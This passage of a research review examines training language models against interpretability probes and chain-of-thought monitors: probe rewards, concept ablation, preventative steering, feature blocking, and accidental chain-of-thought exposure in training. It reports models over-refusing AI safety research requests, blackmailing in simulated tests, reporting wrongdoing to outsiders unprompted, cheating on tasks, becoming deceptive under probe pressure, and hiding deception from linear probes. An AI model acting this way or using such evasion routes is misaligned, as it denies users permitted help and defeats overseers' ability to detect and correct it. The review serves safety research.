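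The probes continued to work after training. Those that detect false claims caught 62 percent of them before training and 61 percent afterwards, but this was the easier test because training had never rewarded the model for changing their scores. In a harder test, Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 attempts, once by reading the fixed copy and once by reading the trained model. Either way, the model dealt with about 55 percent of the false claims that the detection probes had caught. This tests only how the reward probes rank attempts, and a probe could rank attempts well while overrating all of them.

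### Judges that also supplied the labels

All three main studies measured the outcome with a model that had also helped produce the probe's labels, so the probe and the final evaluation could share mistakes.

The problem is most serious in the toxicity experiment, where the same text classifier labelled the probe's training data, measured the final toxicity rate, and provided the training signal for the comparison model that reached 11 percent. Because Wehner and Fritz judged that model by the measure it was directly trained on, its lead over the probe-trained models may overstate how much less toxic it really is.

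Gemini 2.5 Pro had both roles in the hallucination study, where web search and manual checks reduced the risk. In the deception experiment, GPT-4o judged the final answers and was one of three models that wrote the dataset. The overlap is less worrying there, because the prompt states the relevant facts and a lie is any answer that contradicts them. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 91 of 100 answers, and a second look showed that three of the nine disagreements were human errors.

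### Different results from the same kind of probe

A fixed copy keeps the reader from becoming outdated during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning can make a reader outdated, as ordinary training did to Dingeto's frozen probes. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes coding experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat without any probe in the reward came to represent cheating differently. The AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, though a new probe fitted to that task still detected the cheating perfectly. A reward computed from the changing activations could have become worthless partway through training.

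But a fixed copy does not guarantee an honest model. Cundy and Gleave's probe was frozen and read the original model, like the reward probes in the hallucination study, and some of their models still became almost entirely deceptive. The difference in incentives probably mattered more. Their labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth, so a model could earn more reward by exploiting any weakness in the probe. In the hallucination study, a false correction gained the model nothing unless the probe scored it as a good one. An honest strategy was also easy to find, since a model can state what it knows and admit when it is unsure.

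The KL penalty, which discourages drift from a reference model, probably does not explain the difference. In their hallucination study, Prasad and colleagues gave the penalty a small weight of 0.02 and, after 192 steps, replaced the original reference model with the partly trained one. The two studies' rewards have different scales, so their KL weights are not directly comparable, but nothing suggests that Prasad and colleagues kept their model unusually close to its starting point.

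The accuracy of the signal mattered in both studies. In an earlier version of their project, Prasad and colleagues trained the model on Gemma's own written scores for each correction instead of the probes' scores. The model hallucinated more after this training, which they attribute to Gemma being poor at telling good corrections from bad ones. In a later test without training, when the probes were used to choose among 256 attempts, the original model successfully corrected or retracted 34 percent of the false claims that the probes had caught, compared with 22 percent when Gemma's written scores were used.

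## Using interpretability to choose what a model learns

Interpretability can also guide training without a loss term that rewards lower measurements of an unwanted trait. Developers find the direction in the activations associated with the trait, then change the model's computation during training so that there is less pressure to learn the trait.

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was trained to write insecure code and then suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday question. A model can fit such examples by misbehaving only on the narrow task or by misbehaving everywhere. The paper cites research that found misbehaving everywhere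 to be the more stable solution and to require smaller changes to the weights.

### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, deletes a concept from the activations while the model trains. If v is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, each activation h becomes

h′ = h − (h·v)v

The later layers receive h′, which has no component along v, and neither does the gradient passed back to the earlier layers. Strengthening the concept along v can't lower the loss, so training must fit the examples another way. Developers can remove several directions at once, and they stop removing them when training ends.

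*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared CAFT with other methods in nine experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. In each, the training data showed one trait the model should learn and another it should not. For example, one dataset contained reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Measuring both traits matters because a method that kept the model from learning anything would also prevent misalignment.

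On average, CAFT offered a worse trade-off between the two traits than the best methods in the comparison. It did slightly better than inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behaviour in the prompt during training, in three experiments where a prompt could not bring out the unwanted trait. Results varied a lot between experiments, and Riché and colleagues were also testing a competing method of their own.

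### Adding the unwanted direction

Preventative steering does the opposite of CAFT. It relies on persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. To make one for "evil", researchers have a model answer the same questions under an evil and a helpful system prompt, then subtract the average activation of the helpful answers from that of the evil ones. During training they add this vector v to the activations at one layer:

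h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength. They remove the vector when training ends.

A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose a model's activation along v is 1, and the model fits the training examples best when it is 3. Ordinary training raises the activation by 2. If steering adds 2, the activation is 3 and training doesn't need to change the weights. If steering adds 5, the activation is 6, so training lowers the model's own contribution by 3, and the activation is −2 when the researchers remove the vector.

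In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found this reversal when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers. At the start of ordinary training, the updates pushed activations along the evil vector, with an average cosine of 0.012. With steering at strength 2, the updates pushed activations in the opposite direction, with an average cosine of −0.021. Steering also reduced the trait in a model that already had it. After further training on malicious answers, that model scored 61 points lower for evil, on a 100-point scale, than it did without steering.

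Kaczér and colleagues tested preventative steering on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, also with Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the share of answers that a language-model judge rated misaligned but coherent. Higher numbers are better in the columns for the training subject, where the researchers used bad answers to measure whether the model had still learned its narrow task.

| Training data | General questions, no steering | General questions, steering | Training subject, no steering | Training subject, steering |
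|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Steering reduced general misalignment by 97 percent on average, but the model learned its narrow task much less well on three of the four datasets. Each figure comes from a single run.

Steering interfered little with learning from harmless data. The steered model learned algebra with swapped operators about as well as an ordinary model, and answered 49 percent of questions in Faroese correctly, compared with the ordinary model's 42 percent. But in the capital-letters test by Grant and colleagues, where every training answer was both malicious and in capitals, steering reduced the evil score from 92 to 38 and also reduced the harmless use of capitals from 99 to 51 percent. Stronger steering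 nearly eliminated the evil trait, but the model then failed to learn to write in capitals. Steering therefore seems to interfere with learning mainly when the same examples contain both wanted and unwanted behavior.

Using the evil vector during reinforcement learning clearly failed. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a 3-billion-weight model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66 to 91 percent. With the vector, accuracy stayed at 66 percent at strength 1 and fell to 38 percent at strength 5. One possible reason is that the vector also distorts the answers the model writes and learns from.

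Steering can have effects that standard checks miss. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on flattering or hallucinated answers while adding the steering vector for the same trait. Scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, moved by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed. The traits remained common at the highest strength, where the models scored 28 to 76 percent for flattery and 70 to 95 percent for hallucination, compared with 89 to 100 percent without steering.

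The hallucination vector changed refusals more than it changed hallucinations. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled fell from 72 to 4 percent. This improvement was not the aim of the steering. Training on hallucinated answers had apparently weakened refusals, and the vector may mostly have prevented that damage. The flattery vector had smaller effects, which differed between tests. On a 14-billion-weight model, the share of unsafe requests fulfilled rose from 42 to 59 percent in one test and stayed at 48 percent in another. These results also came from single runs.

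A method that doesn't use the model's internals did about as well against emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues mixed 5 percent harmless examples into the training data, choosing ones that an aligned model predicted much better than misaligned models did. This reduced general misalignment by 94 percent and preserved the narrow learning on all four datasets, although the answers were less coherent than with steering. Careful selection of training data is therefore a competitive alternative to interpretability for this problem.

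### Splitting an update into labelled parts

Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to choose what a model learns from each training example. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* illustrates this with a text in which a model does basic arithmetic while speaking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic, but it also makes the model talk like a pirate all the time.

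To see both lessons, Goodfire divides the gradient among the features of a sparse autoencoder. The score for feature k is

score = average over tokens of a × (d · g)

where a is the feature's activation, d is its direction and g is the gradient in the residual stream. The sign shows whether training would strengthen or weaken the feature. In the example, high scores went to features for arithmetic and pirate speech, and also to features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So".

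A developer could then keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate speech, or even reverse that part of the update. The instruction to do so could come from a user's remark, such as a wish that the model would stop talking like a pirate. Goodfire also imagines a language model reviewing what each example would teach, guided by a written set of principles. Paired examples in ordinary and pirate speech could achieve the same result, but Goodfire's approach would need no extra data.

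Goodfire itself reports that the most obvious way to discard a lesson, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient, fails. If the data require the model to learn a concept, the model eventually learns another way to represent it. Grant and colleagues, two of whom work at Goodfire, tested this kind of deletion by removing the gradient's component along the evil vector at every layer and token for one pass through the malicious data. The model scored 89.6 for evil, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training.

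Forcing that component to point away from the trait reduced the score to 0.5, so the direction does matter. But when the researchers did this for longer, the model became incoherent. Unlike both manipulations, CAFT also removes the concept from the activations that later layers use, so this experiment doesn't show that CAFT fails.

Deleting a direction from the gradient is too weak, probably because the model still has to predict the pirate words in the text as well as the sums. Preventative steering supplies the pirate style from outside, so the model can fit the text with less change to its weights. In one experiment by Grant and colleagues, it reduced a small model's pirate-speech score from 95 to 2.5. But supplying the trait is only part of the explanation. On the malicious data, steering at the standard strength raised the loss because the vector added more of the trait than the examples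 required.

Goodfire summarises its approach as "not fighting backprop", meaning that developers should change what the loss favours instead of obstructing the update. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, two of the company's leaders describe the techniques as immature and probably unsuitable for today's most advanced models.

Another method, described in *Gradient Atoms* (2026), computes a gradient for each training document and breaks these gradients into a few recurring components. The best components correspond to recognisable behaviours, which researchers don't have to name in advance.

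Goodfire's later work chooses concepts from preference data before training starts. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, begin with the formula for a fully optimised model and treat the reward as a sum of separate concepts:

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + (1/β) × Σ log cᵢ(y) + constant

Here cᵢ measures how strongly response y shows concept i. If a temporary prompt or steering vector already makes responses that show an unwanted concept more likely by the right amount, training no longer has to add that concept's term. This works neatly only if the concepts are independent.

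Bhalla and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to compare the preferred and rejected responses in Dolci, a public preference dataset. The differences predicted how the features would change in training, with an R² of 0.9. The comparison also showed that some examples taught models to comply with unsafe requests.

Changing one learned behaviour without affecting others was harder. Most methods that suppressed one kind of formatting, such as bold text or emoji, also reduced the other kinds. Sparse autoencoder features were more selective but removed less of the formatting. The researchers also targeted four narrow behaviours, including flattery in answers about physics, but only the reduction in invented web links was statistically reliable.

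### Why an alternative solution matters

Neel Nanda, who helped develop CAFT, argues that success depends on what else the model could learn. If the model can only do a task by defeating the intervention, training will keep pushing it to do so, and the intervention has to be very robust. If the model could also do the task well in an acceptable way, the intervention only has to outweigh the model's tendency to learn the unwanted way. Nanda says this somewhat worked in the original CAFT experiments.

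The argument can be written as a comparison of costs. Let D be how strongly training favours the unwanted solution over the acceptable one, and let p be the cost that the intervention adds to the unwanted solution. The model can also reach the same unwanted behaviour by a route that the intervention does not cover, at an extra cost b. Training should settle on the acceptable solution if

D < p and D < b

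If there is no acceptable solution, D is effectively infinite. Strengthening the intervention raises p but may not change b, so a strong intervention can still fail if there is an easy way around it.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, provide a demanding test. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give bad advice in one field, such as finance, and tried to prevent general misalignment. An acceptable solution existed, since the model could give bad financial advice and behave normally elsewhere. They chose 20 sparse autoencoder features that caused misalignment when they added them to the original model and reduced it when they subtracted them from a misaligned one. For features that rise with misalignment, the loss included the penalty

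λ × Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activation in the model being trained and z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original. (For features that fall with misalignment, the signs are reversed.) Unlike CAFT and preventative steering, this method does reward a better reading, with a gradient through the reader.

Over one pass through the data, the penalty reduced general misalignment by an average of 93 percent across six fields. Performance on the narrow task fell by 4 percent, and incoherent answers rose by less than 3 percentage points. This agrees with Nanda's argument, since blocking a few features was enough to make the model learn mostly the narrow lesson.

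With further training, however, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing the layers after the blocked one did not prevent this. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on the altered model, they found new features in the same layer that could control misalignment. Blocking these as well kept misalignment lower. The model relearned misalignment through other features even though an acceptable, narrow solution was available throughout. That solution may have fitted the data slightly less well than the misaligned one, and a small difference in fit can matter more over a longer run.

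Bhalla and colleagues found a related contrast when they tried to strengthen refusals using data that partly discouraged them. They first steered the model away from refusal on the preferred responses, so that training would have to strengthen refusal to compensate. This worked poorly, and the refusal vector had less influence on the model afterwards. They suggest that the data discouraged refusal, so training rewarded the model for working around the steering. Steering the model towards refusal on the rejected responses worked better, because the vector then accounted for the refusals that the data trained the model to avoid.

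Prasad and colleagues' hallucination training also fits the argument, since their model could earn its reward by correcting or retracting false claims. But none of these comparisons isolates the effect of having an alternative solution. A cleaner experiment would apply the same intervention to two datasets that differ only in whether an acceptable solution exists, and train long enough for detours to appear.

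### Pressure on the unlabelled parts

A commenter in *goodfire and training on interpretability* objects that choosing among labelled parts of an update is safe only if developers know and correctly interpret all the parts, because otherwise the selection pressure moves to the parts they don't understand. *BLOCK-EM* provides direct evidence for this, since misalignment returned through features outside the blocked set.

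Goodfire's scores can miss a trait that training would teach the model. Each score includes the feature's current activation as a factor, so a feature that is inactive on a text scores zero, even if training would activate it. The dictionary may also lack a feature for the trait, as happened with the hidden motive in the model that Anthropic's auditors investigated.

The objection is weaker against methods that supply the trait from outside, for example with a steering vector. If the vector already accounts for what the examples demand, the model is under little pressure to learn the trait elsewhere, but only to the extent that the vector captures the trait. In experiments by Grant and colleagues, steering hardly reduced hallucination scores, which fell from 99 to 86 on one model and from 99 to 98.5 on another. On the first model, the vector had shifted the gradient strongly in the right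 direction before training began, so a favourable initial gradient did not guarantee a good result.

Steering with a persona vector during training can also make that vector a misleading measure of the trait. After training with the evil vector, the model's activations were 7.0 units lower along that vector than the original model's, while ordinary training raised them by 5.7 units. But at the standard steering strength, steered models still scored about 33 out of 100 for evil, compared with 0 for models trained on normal data. A developer who relied on the persona vector would have judged the steered model less evil than the original, even though no reward had depended on that reading.

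## Should interpretability be kept out of training?

Training with an interpretability tool can make the tool unreliable, although some methods avoid this. Some researchers conclude that developers should never train with these tools, so that the tools remain reliable for checking the finished model. Others think this would give up promising methods to protect tools whose value is still unproven.

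### The case for abstaining

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, made an early version of the argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argued that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts rewards it partly for having fewer bad thoughts and partly for having ones that are harder to detect.

In March 2025, Mowshowitz argued that developers should, without exception, train a model only on its output, and never on what analysis shows about how it produced that output. His reason is that developers rely on this analysis to find out that a model is misbehaving. He calls training on it "the most forbidden technique".

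The following month, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compared interpretability to a test set. Machine-learning researchers keep a test set out of training because a model can do well on examples it has already seen without having learned anything general. Amodei recommended that developers treat interpretability the same way when they assess important production models. He said they should be very hesitant to train on its outputs directly, and should also avoid consulting it too often during a training run to decide what to change. Each such decision leaks a little information about the test into the training, though much more slowly than direct training does.

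By a rough calculation, the speeds are very different. A yes-or-no decision conveys at most one bit of information, so ten of them can single out one of 1,024 possible versions of the training process. A pass-or-fail score on each of a million training episodes could convey up to a million bits.

The full argument for abstaining has four premises:

1. To judge whether a model is safe, people need a check that training has not optimised.
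2. Training on a reader makes it a worse check.
3. The damage may spread to other readers.
4. The benefits of training on a reader do not make up for this loss.

### Proxies and held-out checks

Neel Nanda disputed much of this argument in February 2026. He points out that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want. By convention, developers optimise a model's behaviour freely, avoid optimising its chain of thought and leave its activations alone. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to treat activations differently from behaviour, and thinks the answer depends on facts researchers have not yet established. He also thinks some goals may be easier to specify through activations, such as getting a model to behave well for the right reasons and not only because it recognises that it is in training.

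Critics reply that developers need a held-out check, and that activations are the final place they can look for one. Activations produce the chain of thought, which influences the answer. Developers who train on answers can still check the chain of thought, and those who train on the chain of thought can still check the activations. If they train on activations and the signs of bad behaviour disappear, they have nothing further upstream to check.

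This reply is strongest when a reader is the only way to measure the outcome. Prasad and colleagues could train on hallucination probes and then check claims with a web search, which works regardless of how training changed the activations. There is no comparable check for hidden motives. The reply also treats activations as a single thing, whereas Nanda stresses that interpretability includes many techniques. If training breaks linear probes, non-linear ones may still work, and if it breaks every probe for one concept, probes for other concepts may be unaffected.

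Nanda also doubts that interpretability is good enough to serve as a test. He does not trust any existing lie detector, and he regards the interpretability results in Anthropic's safety reports as experimental. Anthropic's interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks investigating Claude Opus 4.6. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that this work would probably have caught a misaligned goal that was active in many contexts, but not one confined to contexts the researchers did not study.

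Still, interpretability tools find things that other checks miss. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) reports that in about 29 percent of behavioural test transcripts, they found signs that Claude Mythos Preview thought it was being tested without writing this down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a case where the model made up a description of an image that nobody had attached. Its written reasoning never acknowledged the problem, but a sparse autoencoder feature for missing attachments was active.

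The case for keeping interpretability out of training also depends on how useful the tools may become. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. If that goal is realistic, developers who make their models harder to interpret now risk losing a much better way to check them later.

The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. One critic predicts that developers will use any useful technique until someone proves that it does damage, and thinks developers should instead have to show that a held-out reader still works. Nanda answers that outsiders could easily test for damage. He adds that finding damage would not settle the matter, since the technique might still have improved the model, or the damaged reader might have been useless anyway.

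Much of this disagreement disappears when research and production models are considered separately. Amodei's rules cover production models, and Nanda does not claim to know whether training on activations would be good for those. He mainly wants researchers to be free to find out. Making interpretability tools less reliable on a small research model does little harm, so it makes sense to require evidence of safety only before a technique is used on a production model.

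Nanda considered that unlikely to happen soon, because companies would have to change complex training software. Others in the same discussion thought the change would take a few days. They also noted that developers have long used something similar. A typical reward model is a language model with a linear layer on top that turns its final activations into a score, which makes it a kind of linear probe. Training on such scores has not obviously ruined interpretability. However, a reward model usually reads its own activations, so the model in training can raise the score only by writing different text. It is therefore a precedent only for probes that read a fixed copy rather than the model being trained.

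### How far the damage spreads

Whether training weakens an interpretability tool depends on how the tool's signal reaches the model's weights. Probes became less accurate in several experiments when gradients were passed through them, but probes that supplied a reward from a fixed copy mostly kept working. Goodfire reports that its hallucination probes continued to work over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. The second premise, that training weakens these tools, is therefore true of some methods and doubtful for others.

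There is less evidence about whether training on one probe makes other interpretability tools less accurate. One of Nanda's critics expects probe rewards to be worse for other tools than gradients, because a gradient can exploit one probe's quirks, whereas a model that learns from rewards may develop habits that many probes miss. In Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiments, the held-out probes stayed accurate, but they were the same kind as the probes used in training.

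Interpretability tools can also become less reliable when nobody trains on their outputs. Redwood Research notes that reinforcement learning on a model's outputs can change its chain of thought. In an April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes one way this could happen. The model's answers to users sometimes include text that resembles its private reasoning. Training makes those answers more pleasant to read, and Anthropic thinks this could carry over to the private reasoning and make the model less likely to disclose secrets there.

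Damage to the chain of thought can also pass from one model to the next. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by earlier Claude models, which had learned from older ones. Some of the oldest had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Abstaining therefore only partly protects the chain of thought, and one mistake can affect several generations of models. Activations are probably less exposed, because a model trained from scratch develops its own. Habits learned from an older model's text could still influence them, though.

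### Separate readers for training and testing

Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability tools in training and another for testing. Training tools run constantly and so have to use little compute, which is why Goodfire would use sparse autoencoders and similar methods. A developer needs to test a model thoroughly only once before release, so it could use slower tools for that, such as activation oracles or AI agents that spend a long time investigating. Goodfire describes all such solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model.

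The value of a second reader depends on whether it misses the same things as the first. If two readers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of flawed models, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose two readers each miss 10 percent. Together they miss 1 percent if their misses are unrelated, 5.5 percent if the correlation is 0.5, and the full 10 percent if they always miss the same models.

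Training can increase both the tools' miss rates and the correlation between their misses. If a model learns to represent deception in a way that no single direction captures, all linear probes may miss it together, however different their mistakes were before. Goodfire recognises that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, so a sparse autoencoder and a linear probe may be less independent than they appear. It has more hope for activation oracles, which can learn more complicated relationships. But the results from such tools can change with the wording of a question, so a more independent tool may also be less reliable.

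Two readers trained on the same labels will both inherit any mistakes in those labels, even if they use different algorithms. They are more likely to be independent if they also use different evidence, such as activations for one and behaviour in realistic tasks for the other. The testing reader also loses some independence each time a developer uses it to choose between versions of the model, even if its score is never part of the reward.

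### Retraining the reader

Developers could respond to a failing probe by fitting a new one and continuing to train. Nanda worries more about this than about training against a frozen probe, and gives the example of retraining a probe every 100 steps.

Let s(w, θ) measure how well a linear probe with coefficients w detects deception in a model with weights θ. Training against a frozen probe w₀ that reads the model in training puts pressure on

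s(w₀, θ)

The model can lower this by moving the information to a different direction, where a new probe can find it afterwards. If developers keep refitting the probe, the pressure is instead on

max over w of s(w, θ)

Moving the information to another direction now helps only briefly, because the next probe will detect it there. The model can either stop deceiving or represent deception in a form that no linear probe can detect.

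A small example shows that such forms exist. Suppose deceptive answers produce the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, and honest answers produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often. The two numbers have the same sign only when the model is deceptive, and later layers could easily compute whether the signs match. But a logistic regression fitted to these activations would give both numbers a coefficient of zero, so it could not distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones.

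Nanda concedes that retraining the probe would probably also make the training more effective. One commenter sees no reason to stop at the first refit, arguing that if the information has moved but a new probe can still find it, continuing is the same gamble as before, which was worth taking. But the risk accumulates over repeated rounds. If each round independently had a 2 percent chance of making deception unreadable, the chance of this happening at some point in 50 rounds would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 percent.

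Experiments have not settled whether probes should be updated during training. Updated probes did better than frozen ones in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, but worse than rewards from a fixed copy in Fel and colleagues' comparison. The danger comes from penalising the model for what an up-to-date reader finds, not from retraining the reader itself. Dingeto's RECAP method retrained its predictors throughout training, but rewarded the model when they were right.

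### When the benefit repays the loss

Whether training on a reader is worthwhile depends on how much it improves the model and how much it weakens the reader as a check. Suppose one training run in ten produces a model with a serious hidden flaw, and a reader kept out of training catches 90 percent of these models. Then 1 percent of all runs produce a flawed model that passes the check.

Now suppose that training on the reader cuts the share of flawed models from 10 to 2 percent, but the reader then catches only a tenth of those that remain. The share of runs that produce an undetected flawed model rises to 1.8 percent. The developer is almost twice as likely to release a flawed model unknowingly, even though flawed models are five times rarer.

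If b is the share of flawed models and t is the reader's true positive rate, with b′ and t′ for their values after training on the reader, training reduces the number of undetected flaws only if

b′(1 − t′) < b(1 − t)

b′ would have to fall below 1.1 percent if t′ were 10 percent, and below 2.5 percent if t′ were 60 percent. If the reader stayed as accurate as before, any improvement in the model would be a gain.

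The fourth premise is therefore likely to hold for some traits and not others. In the hallucination experiment, the model improved and the probes still worked. For hidden motives, nobody knows b or b′ for a production model, and if training weakened the reader, there might be no good way to find out. Nanda similarly expects little harm from using activations to teach a model a better coding style or a user's language, but thinks that training against reward hacking could damage readers of deception more generally.

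### Accidental training on the chain of thought

Developers who intend to keep interpretability out of training don't always succeed. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought. The February 2026 risk report on Opus 4.6 likewise stated that Anthropic did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way.

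Two months later, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The error was confined to office work, computer use through a graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so the February statement about Opus 4.6 was wrong.

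Alex Mallen and Ryan Greenblatt describe two earlier incidents in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026). A comment on the post adds a figure for Opus 4.7. Anthropic disclosed a much smaller exposure for Opus 4.8 in May 2026.

| Model | Cause of the exposure | Share of training episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Apparently, unclear priorities about whether to avoid it | Not given |
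| Claude Opus 4.6 | A first technical error, mostly near the end of training | Under 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | The error later disclosed with Mythos Preview | Not given separately by Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The same error | About 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not given | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Technical errors | About 0.1% |

Reasoning can be available to a reward function without affecting the reward. One commenter argued that the reasoning had no effect on the reward in this case, because a program can verify the results of the affected tasks. Another replied that a reward model would naturally give a lower score for a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic confirms that preference models, which judge the quality of responses, were given the reasoning in some cases. It considers some effect on the model's reasoning plausible but does not know whether any effect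 was significant.

Mallen and Greenblatt criticise Anthropic mainly for its processes. They argue that after the first error in Opus 4.6, the company should have made sure it could not happen again. They warn that similar mistakes could be fatal with more capable systems, especially once AI does much of the development work and people can check less of it.

They estimate that somebody could have found the larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random samples of what the reward code received. That sample is large enough, because if 8 percent of episodes are affected, it will include at least one of them more than 99.9 percent of the time. But an error that affects 0.1 percent of episodes would show up in 100 samples only about 10 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of seeing it would require about 3,000 samples. For rare errors, they suggest an automated test that changes only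 the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the reward changes. They estimate that a reasonably reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks.

The critics do not consider these incidents typical of Anthropic's safety work, because its safety case did not depend much on the chain of thought. They also think current models are not very dangerous. Greenblatt guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do. He suspects the main reason is ordinary training on outputs rather than these incidents, because Claude models do not clearly separate their private reasoning from their answers.

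### What the exposure changed

Anthropic looked for signs of damage in Opus 4.8. In one test, researchers told models to follow simple instructions in their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word, while answering difficult questions. A model that does this easily might also be able to omit information a monitor needs. Opus 4.8 was among the worst at it, which is reassuring. In a second test, it wrote out the known solution steps to mathematics and physics problems about as often as other recent Claude models.

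This kind of control was highest in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and lower in the next two releases, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Exposure may have given the first two models more control over their reasoning, but exposure alone does not explain the pattern, because Opus 4.7 had almost as much of it as Mythos Preview and scored lower. The models also differ in many other ways.

Neither test shows whether a model has stopped writing down bad intentions it would otherwise have mentioned. Redwood Research raised this problem when it reviewed OpenAI's investigation of its accident, in which graders that could see the chain of thought scored 1.5 percent of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the grades, and a general score for how well people could monitor the models stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training for a related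 model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that score.

Redwood's reviewer said this evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern caused by the accident, but described how a serious problem could still go undetected. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1 percent of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only in those episodes. That would be 15 in every million episodes overall (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). Average grades would hardly change, but the model might learn to stop mentioning the desire. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed evidence of this kind at about 3 percent.

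A tiny share of a very large training run can still be a lot of training. If the run for GPT-5.4 Thinking used ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, and access to the reasoning changed 1 percent of the affected grades, those grades would have covered about 1.5 billion tokens. In OpenAI's experiments, similar or larger amounts of pressure left several properties of the reasoning unchanged, but Redwood notes that a rare admission of bad motives might be more sensitive to it.

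### Developers' policies

Both companies say they want to avoid training on the chain of thought. In March 2025, OpenAI recommended against strong optimisation pressure on the chains of thought of leading reasoning models. It regards them as a way to catch cheating that people would otherwise miss, since nobody can realistically review 10,000 lines of complex code by hand. Mallen and Greenblatt praised OpenAI for apparently following this recommendation, before it disclosed that it too had accidentally exposed chains of thought to training. OpenAI found the exposure with a new automatic detection system, and used the system to scan earlier training runs.

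Anthropic's policy rules out training against monitors that read activations, as well as those that read chains of thought. Its April 2026 update lists an exception besides the accident. Mythos Preview learned from transcripts from earlier models, some of which were selected by filters that could see the chain of thought. The company also keeps the monitors that watch its reinforcement learning out of the reward. These monitors appear to be worth protecting, because in a test on realistic examples of reward hacking, they detected about 90 percent of the examples often enough that Anthropic would have treated the problem as severe.

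These rules leave open what developers should do when a held-out check finds a problem. Ignoring the problem would defeat the purpose of the check, but fixing it makes the check less independent. Anthropic tries to limit this effect by separating three sets of data. Its audits and monitoring are the test set. When they reveal a problem, researchers build a small, fixed evaluation that reproduces it and use that to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix come from a third source that resembles neither.

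For example, Claude models had been refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced this to an imbalance between existing training datasets, which made the models refuse prompts written in a certain style. It corrected the imbalance without training on safety research requests, so it could still use those requests to test whether the fix had worked. Fixing blackmail in simulated tests took several months. Anthropic has deliberately not tried to fix some other problems, including models reporting wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative, because it has not studied their causes well enough.

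Anthropic rates the remaining risk of misleading results as low, but outsiders cannot see how often its researchers consult each check before a release. While training Opus 4.8, Anthropic monitored sparse autoencoder features for signs of deception, reward hacking and distress. It never used the features in the reward, but it sometimes fixed problems that they revealed. If those features rarely activate in the finished model, this is weaker evidence that the problems are absent than it would be if nobody had acted on the monitoring.

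## How to validate an interpretability signal as a training target

Developers could test an interpretability signal with medicine's trial-level methods, treating each training run as a trial. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) adapts these methods to a similar problem with software products.

### Evaluations as surrogates for user outcomes

Companies that build products on language models often make small changes to those products, such as using a new prompt or a different model. The reliable way to find out whether a change helps is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results. A cheaper way is to run both versions on a fixed set of tasks and have another language model, the judge, score the answers. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asks when a company can skip the A/B test and rely on the judge's scores.

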